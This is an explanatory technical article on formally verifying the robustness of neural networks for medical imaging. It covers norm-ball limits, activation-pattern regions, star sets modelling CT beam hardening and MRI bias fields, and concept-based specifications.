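Some noise patterns that no scanner would record affect a network far more than ordinary noise does. Suppose a network's score is the sum of 784 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. If every pixel moves by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.02 × 784, or about 15.7. If a coin toss decides each pixel's direction, the score typically moves by only 0.02 × √784, or 0.56. The worst case is 28 times larger than the typical random change here, and it would be 1,024 times larger for a radiograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

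A proof still covers ordinary noise up to the same limit, but a counterexample may be a pattern that random noise would almost never produce. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) therefore favours estimating how likely realistic corruptions are to change the answer, and applies this to MedMNIST. This estimate better reflects daily use in a clinic, but it does not protect against an attacker who designs the noise. Another option is to keep the proof but restrict it to changes that scanners make, such as a shift in overall brightness.

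### The right answer can change inside a ball

In medicine, a small change to an image can be a sign of disease. Suppose a faint lesion brightens a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 0.02. An L∞ ball of radius 0.02 around the healthy image then contains the same image with the lesion added. If a radiologist could see the lesion, a proof that the network classifies every image in the ball as healthy would also prove that the network misses the lesion.

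An L2 ball can be worse, because faint noise across a whole film can have a larger L2 norm than a conspicuous spot. To allow a change of 0.02 in every pixel of a 1,024 by 1,024 film, the ball needs a radius of about 20.5. The same ball allows a patch of 20 by 20 pixels to turn from black to white while the rest of the film stays the same, because that change has an L2 norm of 20.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues looked for this problem in the output of α,β-CROWN. They called a counterexample a false positive if a person would accept the network's new answer. Their hand check implies 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples for one MNIST network at a radius of 0.03, or 11% (the paper prints 12.86%). For small colour photographs, the count was 35 out of 615.

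A change of 0.03 can hardly turn a clear 0 into a 6. In Afzal and colleagues' examples, the reference image was already ambiguous, such as a 0 that also resembled a 6. They therefore let nine other networks vote on each reference image and accepted any label with at least three votes. The network under test could then give any accepted label within the ball. With this looser property, false positives, counted by hand, fell to 22 out of 682, and the number of proofs for that network rose from 294 to 307.

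A set of accepted answers suits films on which radiologists disagree, but it doesn't help when the ball around a healthy film includes images with a lesion. The reference image has one clear label, but the correct label changes elsewhere in the ball. The only remedy is to exclude the images with a lesion or require a different answer for them, and both require someone to describe the lesion.

### Stretching the region around an image

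A ball lets every pixel change by up to the same amount, so its size is limited by the direction in which the network is most fragile. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) describes MaRVeL, a tool that gives each pixel its own interval. MaRVeL tries to make the resulting box so large that widening any interval would let in a counterexample.

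The box starts as the reference image alone. A MIP-based verifier checks it and returns the *weakest points*, the images in the box where the correct class leads its nearest rival by the least. The gradient of the network at these points indicates which sides of the box can move outwards most safely. MaRVeL moves the sides a little and calls the verifier again. If the new box contains a counterexample, MaRVeL returns to the last proved box and freezes the sides whose movement brought the counterexample in. In a demonstration with two inputs, the reference point was (0.075, 0.93). The final box ran from 0.065 to 0.878 for the first input and from 0.649 to 1 for the second.

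On average, the intervals were 5.1 times wider than those from earlier methods. For an MNIST network with 100 neurons, their mean width was 0.196, compared with 0.073 for the widest ordinary ball the same verifier could prove, and they took 42 minutes per image. For a convolutional network with 2,948 neurons, the mean width was only 0.041, after 52 minutes.

The box still surrounds one known image, and it covers a new image only if that image falls inside all 784 intervals. Stretching also worsens the problem of changing labels, because MaRVeL widens an interval until the network's classification is about to change, even if the correct one has already changed. If a network ignored one corner of the lung, the intervals there could grow from black to white, so the box would include films with large lesions in that corner, and the verifier would correctly prove that the network classifies them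 all as healthy.

### Defining a region by the network's own neurons

Geng and colleagues specified the images to verify by which neurons they activate, rather than by their distance from a known image. They observed that images of the same class tend to switch the same neurons on and off, even when their pixels differ greatly. A *neural activation pattern* (NAP) lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the others free. The specified set contains every image that produces those states.

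To find the pattern for a digit, they run all training images of that digit through the network and count how often each neuron is on. They then choose a threshold δ. If δ is 0.99, for example, they put a neuron on the "on" list if it is on for at least 99% of the images, and on the "off" list if it is on for at most 1%. Lowering δ puts more neurons on the lists, which makes the region smaller. Each listed neuron also makes the proof easier, because the verifier need not consider both of its states.

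In the two-pixel network, images with a brighter left pixel turn the first neuron on and the second off. The region for this pattern is the half of the unit square where x₁ is greater than x₂. It contains the valid image (0.9, 0.85), which lies outside the small square around (0.45, 0.45). But it also contains (1, 0), which violates the contrast limit.

The results on MNIST depend heavily on δ. These are the figures for the digit 1:

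| Threshold δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it (of 8,865) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels every image in the region a 1, however far the image is from a known one. The region includes 84% of the test images of a 1, while Geng and colleagues give the figure for neighbourhoods of training images as 0%. At δ = 1, the pattern covers 99% of the test images of a 1, but the network then has counterexamples within 0.2 of a known image.

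The 84% applies only to the digit 1, the class whose images resemble each other most and the only one with a reported proof over the whole region. At the same threshold, the patterns for all ten digits together cover 78% of the test set, so even proofs for every region would leave out about a fifth of the images.

### What a proof about an activation pattern leaves open

The pattern comes from the network that the proof is supposed to check. For example, consider the set of all images that a network labels 1. By definition, the network labels everything in that set a 1, and if it is accurate, the set contains nearly every test image of a 1. But proving this gives no evidence that the images in the set show a 1.

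An activation pattern is more informative than that, because it lists only neurons that behave consistently across the training images. Still, the proof connects those neurons only to the network's answer. The evidence connecting them to real digits comes from the test images. For the digit 1 that evidence is good, since none of the 8,865 images of other digits followed the pattern at δ = 0.99.

The same evidence could mislead in medicine. Suppose the portable X-ray machine on a ward for very ill patients prints a small marker on each film, and a network learns to diagnose pneumonia from the marker. The pattern would include the neurons that respond to the marker. The proof could succeed, and test films from the same hospital would follow the pattern as expected. But a healthy patient's film from that ward could fall inside the region where the verifier has proved that the network reports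 pneumonia.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the regions also contain invalid, "garbage" images. If the verifier returns one as a counterexample, they suggest using it to refine the pattern. A person has to judge the image, and this refinement happens only when the property fails. Garbage images on which the network gives the expected answer go unnoticed, but they don't invalidate the proof.

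Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with ordinary balls around images. They took seven MNIST images from the 2021 contest around which other tools had found counterexamples. When images were also required to follow the pattern at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the property for all seven at a radius of 0.05, and for six at 0.3. The network still misclassifies the original counterexamples, but they don't follow the pattern, so the property no longer covers them. This would protect a user only if a runtime monitor rejected every image that doesn't follow the pattern. The monitor would need little extra computation, since running the network already shows which neurons are on, but at this threshold it would reject 16% of genuine 1s.

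In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove unnecessary neurons from the pattern to cover more images. Their procedure, Coarsen, starts with the full pattern, frees one neuron at a time and calls Marabou after each step to check whether the proof still succeeds. If the proof fails, Coarsen restores that neuron's condition. Every condition left at the end is necessary for the proof. They report that these patterns need far fewer neurons and allow proofs at radii several orders of magnitude larger.

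Calling the verifier for every neuron is slow, so a faster method uses counterexamples and gradients to estimate which neurons matter. This works on VGG-19, a large image classifier, but no current verifier can confirm that the resulting patterns are sufficient for a proof.

Freeing a neuron can only add images to the region. Some may be unseen digits that the longer pattern wrongly excluded, and others may be garbage or digits of another class. Coarsen extends the region as far as it can while the network's answer stays the same, whether or not the added images show the digit.

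## How can knowledge of imaging physics and anatomy be written as a set of inputs?

A norm ball lets every pixel change independently, but a scanner's physics usually changes many pixels together. If the receiving coil of an MRI scanner picks up signals from one side of the body more strongly, that whole side of the image gets brighter. A physicist can describe such a change by a fixed pattern and a strength. Varying the strength gives a set with far fewer images than a ball, and no scanner would record most of the images it leaves out.

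### Star sets

The usual way to write such a set down is a *star set*. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, the description of the latest version of the NNV verifier, define it as all images

x = c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where Pa ≤ q

Here c is a base image, each v is a pattern the same size as the image, and each a is a weight that sets how much of the pattern to add. Pa ≤ q is a list of linear inequalities that the weights must satisfy.

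For the two-pixel camera, the star set with c = (0.45, 0.45) and the pattern v₁ = (1, 1), where a₁ is between −0.05 and 0.05, describes a change in overall brightness. It is a diagonal line through the small square used earlier, along which both pixels are equal. Adding a second pattern, v₂ = (1, −1), with a₂ between −0.01 and 0.01, allows a slight difference between the pixels. An L∞ ball is also a star set, with one pattern for each pixel.

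A verifier can pass a star set through a network layer by layer. A layer that computes weighted sums acts on the base image and on each pattern separately, and the limits on the patterns' weights stay the same. In the two-pixel network, the first neuron receives x₁ − x₂. The base image contributes 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, the brightness pattern contributes 1 − 1 = 0, and the second pattern contributes 2 times its weight a₂. The first neuron therefore receives 2a₂, and the second receives −2a₂.

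The ReLU then causes some loss of precision. The first neuron's input can lie anywhere between −0.02 and 0.02, so the neuron may be on or off. The verifier replaces its output with a new weight b₁ that has three linear limits: b₁ ≥ 0, b₁ ≥ 2a₂ and b₁ ≤ a₂ + 0.01. For the other neuron, the upper limit is b₂ ≤ −a₂ + 0.01. Adding the two upper limits cancels a₂ and gives a maximum contrast of 0.02, which is exact in this case. In a large network, each neuron that may be on or off adds another weight and three more limits, and the enclosure gets looser.

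### Beam hardening as a pattern

CT scans offer a good example because the physics is well understood. An X-ray tube emits photons of many energies, and tissue absorbs the low-energy ones more readily. The beam that leaves a thick body therefore has a higher average energy than the beam that entered, which physicists call *beam hardening*. Suppose that half of the photons belong to an energy that a material weakens at a rate of 0.4 per centimetre, and half to an energy that it weakens at 0.2. Over a path of L centimetres, the scanner measures an average attenuation per centimetre of

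−ln(½e^(−0.4L) + ½e^(−0.2L)) / L

This is 0.295 for a path of 1 cm but only 0.223 for 30 cm of the same material. Simple reconstruction software assumes a single energy, so it reconstructs the lower figure as a less dense material. Rays through the middle of the body have the longest paths, so the middle of the image looks too dark, an effect called cupping.

The simplest star set for cupping has one weight:

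x = c − a·v

The pattern v equals 1 at the centre of the image and falls to 0 at the edge, and a is the loss of brightness at the centre. Stuart and Duggirala (2025) use this set in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, where v falls evenly from centre to edge.

The true pattern is curved. For a round, uniform object of radius R, the leading correction to the single-energy formula grows with the square of the path length. Reconstruction turns this correction into a darkening proportional to √(1 − (r/R)²) at a distance r from the centre. Halfway to the edge, the darkening is 87% of its maximum, whereas the even slope gives 50%. Using the better pattern would add no computation for the verifier, because the set would still have only one weight.

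Other parts of the physics are harder to include. Patients aren't round or uniform, so the pattern depends on each patient's bones and body shape. Dense bones also produce dark streaks between them, which a smooth cup-shaped pattern can't reproduce. An engineer could simulate the streaks for a given patient and add them as a second pattern with its own weight. Scanners correct for beam hardening, so the set should describe what remains after the correction.

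### Verifying a kidney network

Stuart and Duggirala applied star sets to a network that finds kidneys in CT scans. Their TensorStar is a three-dimensional version of the ImageStar, a star set for two-dimensional images from *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020). The network is a 3D U-Net, a common design for segmentation. It shrinks the scan to detect features, then enlarges it again to label every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as kidney or background.

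They trained it on 30 cases from KiTS, a public collection of scans from patients with kidney tumours. To keep verification manageable, they reduced each scan from 128 voxels per side to 32. The network still performs about 460,000 ReLU operations, and bounding each one requires solving two linear optimisation problems. Running these in parallel and moving the weighted sums to a graphics processor made the verifier about ten times faster.

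A voxel is fragile if the network labels it differently in at least one image in the set than in the reference image. *Fragility* is the number of fragile voxels divided by the number that the network labels as kidney in the reference image. It can exceed 1 because background voxels can change too. The verifier only has bounds on each voxel's score, so it sorts voxels into those that certainly keep their label, those that certainly change it, and "unstable" ones that might do either.

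Apart from beam hardening, they tested "darkening", which changes only voxels brighter than a threshold, and patches, small regions whose brightness varies within a range. These are some of their results for one scan, image 35:

| Change | Setting | Fragility | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening | Voxels above 240, factor 0.005 | 0.006 | 44 minutes |
| Darkening | Voxels above 128, factor 0.005 | 0.25 | 35 hours |
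| Darkening | Voxels above 128, factor 0.01 | No result | Over a week |
| Patch | Size 3, brightness 100 to 102 | 0.17 | 18 hours |
| Patch | Size 5, brightness 100 to 102 | No result | Over a week |
| Beam hardening | Central loss of 50 to 51, one slice | 0.11 | 18 hours |
| Beam hardening | Central loss of 50 to 150, several slices | No result | Out of memory |

The beam-hardening set that the verifier could handle is only one unit wide on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. It doesn't contain the original scan, in which the extra loss is zero, or any milder cupping. Of the 19 fragile voxels, 18 change their label for every loss between 50 and 51, so running the network once on a scan with a loss of 50.5 would have revealed them. The 18 hours of computation added a proof that at most one other voxel changes anywhere in that range. Two other scans gave fragilities of 0.19 and 0.33, after 83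 and 15 hours. Verification over the wider set failed on all three scans, on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. That set also covered more slices, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty came from the wider range.

The darkening results have a different problem. If a voxel has a brightness of 200 and the factor is 0.005, darkening it by up to 0.5% should leave it between 199 and 200. Stuart and Duggirala instead give the interval [0, 1], which makes the voxel almost black. The experiments probably did this too, because the results are inconsistent with slight dimming. If the voxels were only dimmed, lowering the threshold would let more of them darken, so each set of images would contain the previous one. A voxel that the network mislabels on every image in the larger set would also be mislabelled on every image in the smaller one, so the number of such voxels couldn't rise. For image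 35, it rose from 1 at a threshold of 240 to 41 at a threshold of 128. If the experiments did erase the bright voxels, the darkening figures are little evidence of how the network handles a slightly underexposed scan.

Stuart and Duggirala believe their 2025 paper is the first on verifying neural networks for medical imaging. However, *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) had already covered networks trained on fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data from New York University. It also used a physical model of the scanner, and its tool handled networks with up to 6.5 million ReLUs. Those networks performed classification rather than segmentation, so the 2025 paper may still be the first to verify a three-dimensional segmentation network for medical scans.

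### Can the standard format express changes that pixels share?

Stuart and Duggirala also argue that VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, can't represent beam hardening because the changes in different voxels depend on a common variable. They are right that a user can't declare an extra variable for the strength a. In the grammar that Roy and colleagues give for version 2.0, every variable belongs to a network's inputs, outputs or hidden layers.

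But the user can eliminate a. At the central voxel, v equals 1, so x₀ = c₀ − a and therefore a = c₀ − x₀. Substituting this into the formula for any other voxel gives

xᵢ = cᵢ − vᵢ(c₀ − x₀)

This is a linear equation between two inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows sums, products and equalities, and Roy and colleagues state that it has the same arithmetic and comparisons as version 1.0. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, likewise describe properties in the earlier version as general formulas over inputs and outputs. For the two-pixel camera, a change in overall brightness needs only two lines in addition to the limits on each pixel:

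```
(assert (<= X0 X1))
(assert (<= X1 X0))
```

Together they force the two pixels to be equal. A volume of 32,768 voxels needs 32,767 equations, which makes a long but valid file. A verifier designed for a separate range on each pixel may reject the equations.

There is a simpler way, which works with ordinary verifiers. The formula x = c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ is itself a layer of a neural network. Its inputs are the weights a, its connection strengths are the patterns v, and its constant terms are the base image c. Putting this layer in front of the network f gives a new network

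g(a) = f(c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ)

The inputs of g are physical strengths instead of pixels. For beam hardening, g has one input, and the whole precondition fits on one line:

```
(assert (and (<= 50 X0) (<= X0 51)))
```

If the formula can produce values below black, a ReLU after the new layer sets them to zero, as happens in a real image file. The verifier must still support the rest of the network, and this was a separate obstacle for Stuart and Duggirala. The developers of α,β-CROWN confirmed that they had not tested it on three-dimensional inputs.

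The new layer has to be rebuilt for every reference scan, and the file being verified is no longer the one the hospital runs. Roy and colleagues make the second objection to merging networks in general. Their version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, so a user could keep the new layer in a separate file and add equations connecting its outputs to the original network's inputs.

### Why shared changes make proofs easier

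A verifier benefits from the new layer only if it keeps track of the shared weights. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, prove that plain interval arithmetic gains nothing from the layer when the change is a shift in brightness. In the two-pixel network, if a lies between −0.05 and 0.05, interval arithmetic gives each pixel the range 0.4 to 0.5 without recording that they move together. It again returns a maximum contrast of 0.2, although the true contrast is always zero. Linear bound propagation writes both pixels as 0.45 + a, so a cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Henriksen and Lomuscio also trained networks with both kinds of bounds, and the tighter kind led to certified robustness up to 31% higher.

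Having few inputs also makes it practical to cut the inputs into pieces. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, did this for blurring. Let B be a fully blurred copy of the image I. The images between the two are

x = I + z(B − I), with z from 0 to 1

This is a star set with one pattern, B − I. The verifier checked ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters, on inputs near each of 50 small colour photographs. For a blur that averages each pixel with its eight neighbours, at any strength up to the maximum, it found 32 proofs and 18 counterexamples and never timed out.

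They then tried an older method, which lets each pixel vary independently between the smallest and largest values in its neighbourhood. It gave a counterexample for each of the same 50 photographs. For at least 32 of them, the verifier had already proved the network safe against the first kind of blur, so the counterexample can't be an image blurred that way. The older method's set of inputs covers many other kinds of blur, but it also includes patterns that no single blur produces.

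The network itself often failed under larger blurs. When the average extended over nine by nine pixels, 10 of the 50 photographs had a proof and the other 40 had a real counterexample. That blur is severe for a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, and a person might not recognise some of the objects either.

### Bias fields in MRI

MRI scans often have a *bias field*, a smooth variation in brightness caused by imperfections in the scanner's magnetic fields and coils. It multiplies each pixel by a factor that changes slowly across the image. Multiplication may seem to rule out a star set, but the reference image is fixed, so multiplying it by a weighted sum of smooth patterns gives a weighted sum of fixed images. Henriksen and Lomuscio use polynomials. In one dimension, with n pixels, a field of order k multiplies pixel i by

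a₀ + a₁(i/n) + a₂(i/n)² + … + aₖ(i/n)ᵏ

When a₀ = 1 and the other weights are zero, the image does not change. A two-dimensional field of order three has 16 weights, and an optional second field, which is added instead of multiplied, has another 16.

The choice of polynomials affects which fields the set contains. Suppose each of the 16 weights can move by 0.01. Near the corner where both coordinates are close to zero, only the constant term matters, and the brightness can change by about 1%. At the opposite corner, all 16 terms equal 1, and the brightness can change by 16%. The physics of a scanner gives no reason for this difference. Measuring the coordinates from the centre of the image would remove it.

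*Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) describes the field by its values at a regular grid of control points and interpolates smoothly between them. A physicist can then limit the field at each point directly. The grid holds the logarithm of the field, so each pixel is multiplied by eˢ, where s is the interpolated value at that pixel. This factor is not linear in s, but a verifier can still bound it. For s between −0.1 and 0.1, eˢ differs from 1 + s by at most 0.0052, so for a pixel of brightness 200 the linear formula is off by about one grey level at most. The set can use the linear formula with shared weights and add a small independent range at each pixel to cover this error. It will then contain every image with such a field, plus some images with slight additional noise.

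### Noise and patient motion

Measurement noise can't be described by a few weights. An MRI scanner records random errors in two channels and combines them into one brightness value, which gives Rician noise. In bright areas this is close to ordinary bell-shaped noise, which has no maximum, so any bounded set must leave some noise out. With limits of four standard deviations, an average of about four pixels fall outside in an image of 256 by 256 pixels, and fewer than 2% of images have every pixel inside. At six standard deviations, only about one image in 7,700 has a pixel outside. But the set is then an L∞ ball again, with the same unrealistic worst cases as before.

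Patient motion is difficult for a different reason. An MRI scanner measures how strongly waves of different widths and directions are present in the image, usually one row of measurements at a time. Software then adds up the waves to form the pixels. If the patient moves halfway through the scan, the early measurements describe one position and the later ones another, which produces ghostly copies of edges.

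Mixing the original image I with a simulated scan M that includes motion, as in the blur example, would describe small movements poorly, even though the mixed images form a star set. A mixture halfway between I and M is not the scan of a patient who moved half as far. For example, if a wave repeats every 25.6 pixels, moving it by 12.8 pixels turns its peaks into troughs, so an equal mixture of the original and moved waves is flat. A wave that has moved 6.4 pixels is as strong as the original.

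A correct set has to follow the curve that the image traces as the movement grows. The method used for the logarithm of the bias field also works here. It cuts the range of movements into short pieces, replaces the curve with a straight line on each piece, and adds a margin that covers the difference. Each new direction of movement multiplies the number of pieces needed.

Some faults in the raw data are easier to write as a set of inputs. A single false value in an MRI recording, from an electrical spark for example, adds one wave across the whole image. This is called a herringbone artefact. Before the scanner combines its two channels, the artefact is exactly a fixed pattern multiplied by a strength. Madaan, Sodickson and colleagues simulated herringbone artefacts, Rician noise, bias fields and motion on fastMRI scans. They found that such scans reduce the performance of a common technique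 that uses averages stored during training to keep a network's signals in a steady range.

### Turning, stretching and bending

A patient may also lie at a slight angle, and rotation behaves like motion. Mixing a chest film turned 5 degrees left with one turned 5 degrees right gives two faint copies of each rib, whereas the upright film shows one clear copy. Brückner and Lomuscio note that efficient verification against rotation, scaling and similar changes requires more than a layer in front of the network. One option is to divide the range of angles into small intervals and bound each pixel's value over each one, again with a shared weight for the angle and a margin for the error.

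Bending needs more weights because each part of the image can move by a different amount. Limiting how differently neighbouring parts can move keeps the deformation smooth. Without these limits, the set would include images in which ribs break into disconnected pieces.

The postcondition also has to reflect how each transformation affects the correct output. A bias field leaves the kidney where it is, so the correct segmentation stays the same. If the scan rotates, the correct segmentation rotates with it, and a network that returns the original segmentation is wrong. For classification, a small rotation usually leaves the label unchanged, but mirroring a chest film makes the heart appear on the patient's right side, which is a rare condition, so the correct label can change.

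### Searching over physical strengths

Counterexample searches can use the same weights. In *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020) searched, without a learned image generator, for bias fields that made a network segment the heart badly. The program applies a field to the scan, runs the network and measures the error. It then calculates how a small change at each control point would affect the error, and adjusts the field to increase the error while keeping the field's strength within a limit.

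Chen and colleagues trained the network on the altered scans with their original labels. They report that it became more robust and generalised better, especially when few labelled scans were available. This is evidence that bias fields matter for such networks. However, the search can stop at a field that is worse only than similar fields and miss a more harmful one.

The search can be much more thorough when there are only one or two weights. For beam hardening, 1,001 runs of the kidney network would cover central losses from 50 to 150 in steps of 0.1. The verifier ran out of memory on that range. For geometric changes, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that their tool GeoRobust finds the worst transformation for a ResNet50 classifier with high precision in a few seconds on average. They tested it on 18 classifiers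 of ordinary photographs.

A counterexample of this kind is also easier to assess than a pattern of pixel noise. A physicist who reads "bias field, 30% brighter on the left" can compare it with measurements from the scanner. If the measured difference never exceeds 10%, the counterexample is spurious and the limit on the bias field was too wide.

### Anatomical constraints

Knowledge of anatomy can be written as a *statistical shape model*, which describes how an organ's outline varies between people. Researchers mark corresponding points on many outlines, compute the average and find the main ways in which the outlines differ from it. A new outline is the average plus a weighted sum of these differences, with each weight usually limited to three standard deviations. The allowed outlines form a star set. Because this set contains outlines instead of images, a network that reads pixels also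 needs some kind of image simulator to turn each outline into a scan.

Such limits exclude even some healthy people. If 20 weights are independent and normally distributed, about 5% of people will have at least one weight more than three standard deviations from the mean. The problem is worse for patients, because disease often changes anatomy in ways the limits rule out. A tumour changes the kidney's outline, and every patient in KiTS has been treated for one. A proof restricted to normal kidneys would not cover many of the people the network was built for.

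Symmetry has the same weakness. A user could require each pixel on the left of a chest film to be close in value to its mirror image on the right, which is a simple linear condition. The heart violates this condition even in healthy people. A collapsed lung makes one side darker than the other, so for a network that detects collapsed lungs, the condition would mainly exclude the films that show one.

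A limit on organ volume is hard to use as a precondition because calculating a kidney's volume requires knowing which voxels belong to the kidney, and finding them is the network's task. The limit is easier to apply to the network's output, where it can flag implausible segmentations. It would still raise false alarms for patients with a very large kidney or only one kidney.

*Anomaly-Aware 3D Segmentation of Knee Magnetic Resonance Images* (Woo, Engstrom and colleagues, 2022) describes a related difficulty with knee scans, which may contain abnormalities besides the one being examined. Defining a separate set of inputs for each known condition would help, since a VNN-LIB query can join sets with "or", but these sets wouldn't cover combinations or diseases that nobody listed.

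A more promising use of anatomy is to compare versions of the same patient's scan. A bias field can't change the size of a kidney, so the user can require the network's estimate of the kidney's volume to change by no more than, say, 5% under any bias field in the set. This condition applies whether the kidney is healthy, enlarged or contains a tumour. Like any test of stability, it can't reveal a network that misses the tumour every time.

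### Who sets the limits?

The limits on the weights determine what a proof covers, so they should come from measurements. For CT, a medical physicist can scan a *phantom*, a test object of known composition such as a cylinder of water. Every part of the water should have the same brightness, so the difference between the centre and the edge shows how much cupping remains after the scanner's correction. Scanning phantoms of different sizes can show how the cupping varies with body size.

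Stuart and Duggirala don't link their central loss of 50 grey levels to such a measurement. CT brightness is normally measured on the Hounsfield scale, where water is 0 and fat is around −100. If their 255 grey levels covered 400 Hounsfield units, a common width for viewing soft tissue, a loss of 50 levels would be about 78 Hounsfield units. That would make watery tissue look almost like fat, and a scanner with an error that large would normally be sent for repair.

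For MRI, the bias field depends partly on the patient's body, so scanning a phantom captures only part of it. *MRI bias field correction with an implicitly trained CNN* (2022) calls bias fields "inherently unknown", since nobody has a copy of the patient's scan without one. Engineers can estimate the field with correction software, but the software's errors carry over into the limits. Scanners can also provide direct information about their coils. In *Improved bias field correction by combining Deep Learning and pre-scan information*, a project with the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, Krieg, Liu and colleagues use data from a short scan taken before the main one.

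If a physicist measures the cupping in 59 randomly chosen scans and takes the largest value as the limit, she can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future scans from the same source will stay below it. A new scanner, a software update or a different patient population can change the distribution, so the limit may no longer hold. The guarantee also covers only one weight. If very large patients have both strong cupping and strong noise, separate limits on the two will allow combinations that never occur, such as strong cupping with hardly any noise.

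The reference scan already has some cupping, so the weight in the formula is the difference in cupping from that scan. The weight can be negative because another scan may have less cupping. If the reference scan has a central loss of 4 units and measured losses range from 0 to 10, the weight should run from −4 to 6.

Radiologists have to decide where the intended use ends. A physicist can show them the same scan with increasing amounts of motion and ask when they would order a new one. The scanner can still produce images with more motion than that, but nobody should submit them to the network. If radiologists disagree, a proof should cover images up to the most tolerant limit, while a search for counterexamples should stay within the strictest.

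## How can a verifier use concepts that experts recognise but cannot write as formulas?

A radiologist can tell at a glance whether the border of the heart is visible on a chest film. Pneumonia in the part of the lung next to the heart often blurs that border, so a hospital might want a proof that a network never reports clear lungs when the right heart border has disappeared. But the border lies in a different place in every patient, and nobody can describe its absence with a list of pixel inequalities or a few patterns from physics.

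Researchers have asked experts for something easier than a formula, such as labels, a sentence or quick judgements about altered images. Software, often another neural network, then translates the expert's answer into mathematics, so any proof depends on how well it translates.

### A detector attached to the last layers

Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove that Audi's steering network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. People label road images by whether the road bends this way, and a small network called an *input property characteriser* is trained to reproduce the labels. Its inputs are the activations (output values) of the neurons in one of the steering network's last layers, rather than the image itself. The verifier then searches for activations that the characteriser classifies as a strong right bend but that produce a steering output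 far to the left.

Suppose, as an invented example, that this layer has only two neurons, n₁ and n₂:

- The characteriser answers yes if n₁ − 0.5n₂ > 0.3.
- The steering output is s = n₁ − n₂, where positive numbers mean right and anything below −0.5 means far left.

Both activations stayed between 0 and 1 on all training images. When the characteriser outputs yes, n₁ is greater than 0.3 + 0.5n₂, so s is greater than 0.3 − 0.5n₂. This is at least −0.2 if n₂ is at most 1. The network therefore can't steer far left, and the property holds.

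The verifier can ignore all the earlier layers because every image produces some pair (n₁, n₂), and both the characteriser and the steering output depend only on that pair. If no pair leads to the forbidden combination, no image does either. Ignoring the earlier layers makes the method practical for networks with millions of neurons.

However, the proof needs the limit on n₂, because at n₁ = 1.31 and n₂ = 2 the characteriser would output yes and the network would steer far left. Guaranteed limits for the full pixel cube are often too wide for a proof, so Cheng and colleagues used the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training images. These limits were often still too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. If two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, their separate ranges include the pair (1,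 0), but the recorded difference excludes it. The runtime monitor must check all these limits on every new image.

The training images came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, in different weather and lanes. Cheng and colleagues used a MIP-based verifier to prove that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, as long as the activations stay within the limits. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on in such a bend, and they suspect a weakness in the network.

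The invented example shows another possible reason. At n₁ = 0.65 and n₂ = 0.6, the characteriser outputs yes and s is only 0.05, which is almost straight on. This pair violates the stricter property, but perhaps no image can produce it. An expert can't tell by looking whether one could, because the verifier returns two activations instead of a picture.

### What the characteriser's mistakes do to the guarantee

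The proof covers the images that the characteriser classifies as showing a right-hand bend, which may not be exactly the images that show one. Cheng and colleagues first assume that the characteriser classifies every image correctly. They then drop this assumption and write γ for the probability that an image shows the bend but the characteriser misses it. The proof doesn't cover such an image, so they claim only a statistical guarantee, with probability 1 − γ, on the condition that the network behaved safely on every training image that the characteriser missed.

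Because γ is a share of all images, the guarantee can sound stronger than it is. Suppose the right heart border is invisible on 2% of a hospital's images, and a characteriser misses half of those. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee has a probability of 99%, but the proof doesn't cover half the images it was meant for. The hospital should ask for the miss rate among images without a visible border, which is 50% here.

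The films that the characteriser misses are also likely to include many that the network gets wrong, because the characteriser uses the same activations as the network's final layers. If the earlier layers lose the information that the border is missing, neither the characteriser nor the final layers can recover it. The precondition then excludes the film in the situation where the network is most likely to be wrong. The figure of 1 − γ is still correct, because it already allows for a failure on every missed film.

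A false yes can prevent the verifier from proving a true property, but it can't make an existing proof wrong. If the characteriser reports a bend on a straight road, a network that rightly drives straight on will violate the rule against driving straight on at a bend. The verifier may then be unable to prove that the network follows the rule, even if it does so on every real bend.

The activations contain almost no useful information about some concepts. Cheng and colleagues tried to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, but the characteriser did little better than chance. They explain that a network tends to discard information not needed for its output. Developers could attach the characteriser to an earlier layer, where more information may remain, but the verifier would then have more layers to analyse.

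Another option is to use a second neural network to detect the concept from the image itself. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) call this a *specification network* in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. In their main example, it recognises stop signs, so a verifier can use the rule "if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network must slow down". They recommend training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't make the same systematic errors. They suggest that regulators could supply such networks.

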